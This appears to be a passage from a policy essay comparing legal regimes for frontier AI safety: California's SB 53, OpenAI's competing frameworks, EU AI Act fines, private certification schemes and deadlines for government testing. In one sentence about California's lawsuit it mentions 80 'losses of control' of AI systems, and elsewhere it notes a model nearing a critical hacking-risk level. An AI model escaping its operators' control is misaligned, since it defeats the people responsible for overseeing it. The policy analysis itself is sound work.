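If a company writes that outside experts will test every model before release and then skips a test, it violates SB 53. In 2023 the White House could only have complained. Employees can help the state find out about violations, because the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. Large developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report violations inside the company, according to a summary by the law firm O'Melveny.

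The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group argued that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident" it had complied.

Three months later OpenAI published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. It kept its older Preparedness Framework as company policy. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the legally enforceable one weaker:

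| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the "critical" risk level | Stop further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | The company works with third parties | The company "may" seek outside input |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

As with the Accord's roadmaps, a company that writes its own targets has reason to promise less if someone can enforce them. The comparison comes from a critic of OpenAI, and the timing does not prove that the accusation over Codex caused the change. The older policy has also continued to influence OpenAI, which paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached the critical level for hacking.

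That pause exposed a gap in the older framework too. OpenAI had planned to write the safeguards for critical models before it built one, but had not done so when it decided that Astra might qualify. SB 53 can hold a company to its plan, but that helps little if the plan has no safeguards for the most dangerous models.

In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI Report Card* lists shutdown controls and independent audits among the company's proposals. The request may be both sincere and self-interested, since the new rules would also bind OpenAI's rivals.

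### What a fine costs

Take an invented developer with $20 billion of annual revenue. The EU can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover:

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of the same revenue. For a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, it is 0.2 per cent. If better safeguards cost $100 million, the EU's maximum fine makes them worth buying once the chance of punishment exceeds one in six. A single Californian fine would not make them worth buying even if punishment were certain, because the attorney general would have to prove at least 100 violations for the fines to match the cost of the safeguards.

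The penalties in California's lawsuit depend even more on how a court counts. If it treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each once, the total would be $5 billion. The state's demand for profits and for changes in testing could also cost far more than the smaller figure. OpenAI therefore cannot easily predict what a loss would cost, and neither can a rival deciding how much to spend on avoiding a similar suit.

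Each of the legal arrangements compared in the table is weak at a different point. The last row covers a proposal for private oversight that is discussed later.

| Arrangement | Can the standard rise without a new bargain? | Who proves compliance or failure? | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's undertakings | Yes, if the nonprofit's committee demands more | The attorney general must prove a breach in court | A court order, with no set fine |
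| EU Code and AI Act | Yes, as the state of the art improves | The developer must show how it complies, but the Commission must establish a breach before fining it | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Only if the developer revises its framework | The attorney general must prove a violation | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Private certification | Yes, if the certifier raises it | The developer must satisfy the certifier | Loss of protection from some lawsuits |

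Europe's arrangement is the strongest on paper in all three respects. Like the law that eventually replaced the carmakers' pledge, it holds each company responsible for its own failure. But the 3 per cent fine is a maximum, and the Commission may hesitate to impose it if it wants American developers to keep offering their models in Europe.

### Protection from lawsuits as payment

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes rewarding developers rather than fining them. The government would authorise and supervise private bodies that certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for harm) when customers misuse their models.

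Private certification is attractive because a certifier can pay experts more than a government agency can and change its standard without waiting for a legislature. Congress could decide who may judge a model's safety without agreeing on what a safe model is.

But protection from lawsuits is worth most to the developer whose models do the most harm. Suppose one developer expects to pay $200 million a year in damages for its customers' misuse, and a more careful one expects to pay $20 million. If certification costs each of them $50 million a year, the first joins and the second stays out. This might be useful, since the first developer needs more supervision. But if its new safeguards only reduce the damage from $200 million to $150 million, the victims bear $150 million in losses that the developer would otherwise have paid for. The certifier therefore has to require safeguards strong enough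 to make up for the lost threat of lawsuits.

Certifiers may also compete for customers by being lenient. The government could withdraw a lax certifier's authorisation, but it could identify one only with some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. The same problem affects the Accord's auditors, but they do not give legal protection to the companies that hire them.

Two other American proposals, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026 and a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also offer developers legal benefits in exchange for commitments. How much safety a government can get this way depends on how much the benefit is worth to the developer. An exemption from SB 53 alone would be worth little to a large developer because the fines are so small. Protection from suits like California's could be worth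 billions, and a legislature that granted it in exchange for a few reports would get too little in return.

### Testers with deadlines

Developers reasonably want a time limit on any government test required before a benefit or a release, but such a test constrains them only if the agency has the capacity to finish it in time. Suppose six developers each submit five models a year, and a proper test takes one team a month. An agency with two teams can test 24 of the 30 models. If developers may release a model once the deadline passes, six models a year reach the public untested, and a developer that wants to hide a problem can submit its model in the busiest month. If models have to wait, the queue grows by six a year and the agency comes under pressure to shorten its tests.

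More teams would fix this shortage, but they would not solve the problem Britain's AISI had in December, when a test that had taken five months to build proved too easy. If that happened under a legal deadline, a model could receive official approval on the basis of an inadequate test.

OpenAI (2025) made a related argument against state regulation in a letter to California, saying that national bodies such as CAISI could carry out reviews that "a state simply cannot do", partly because they have access to sensitive information. That is true of classified tests, though CAISI's budget and turnover of directors weaken the argument. California has started to build its own capacity. Bonta's office plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws, according to the lawyers Hirst and Hossain.

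The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation has a nine-year expiry. An expiry date gives Congress a chance to demand more, and if the companies' legal benefits expire too, they have a reason to negotiate again. But compliance may weaken as the date approaches. Nine years is also a long time between revisions; South Korea, which revises its targets every six months, would do so 18 times in that period. Unless an agency can raise the standard in the meantime, developers would spend most of the nine years meeting requirements written for models they no longer use.
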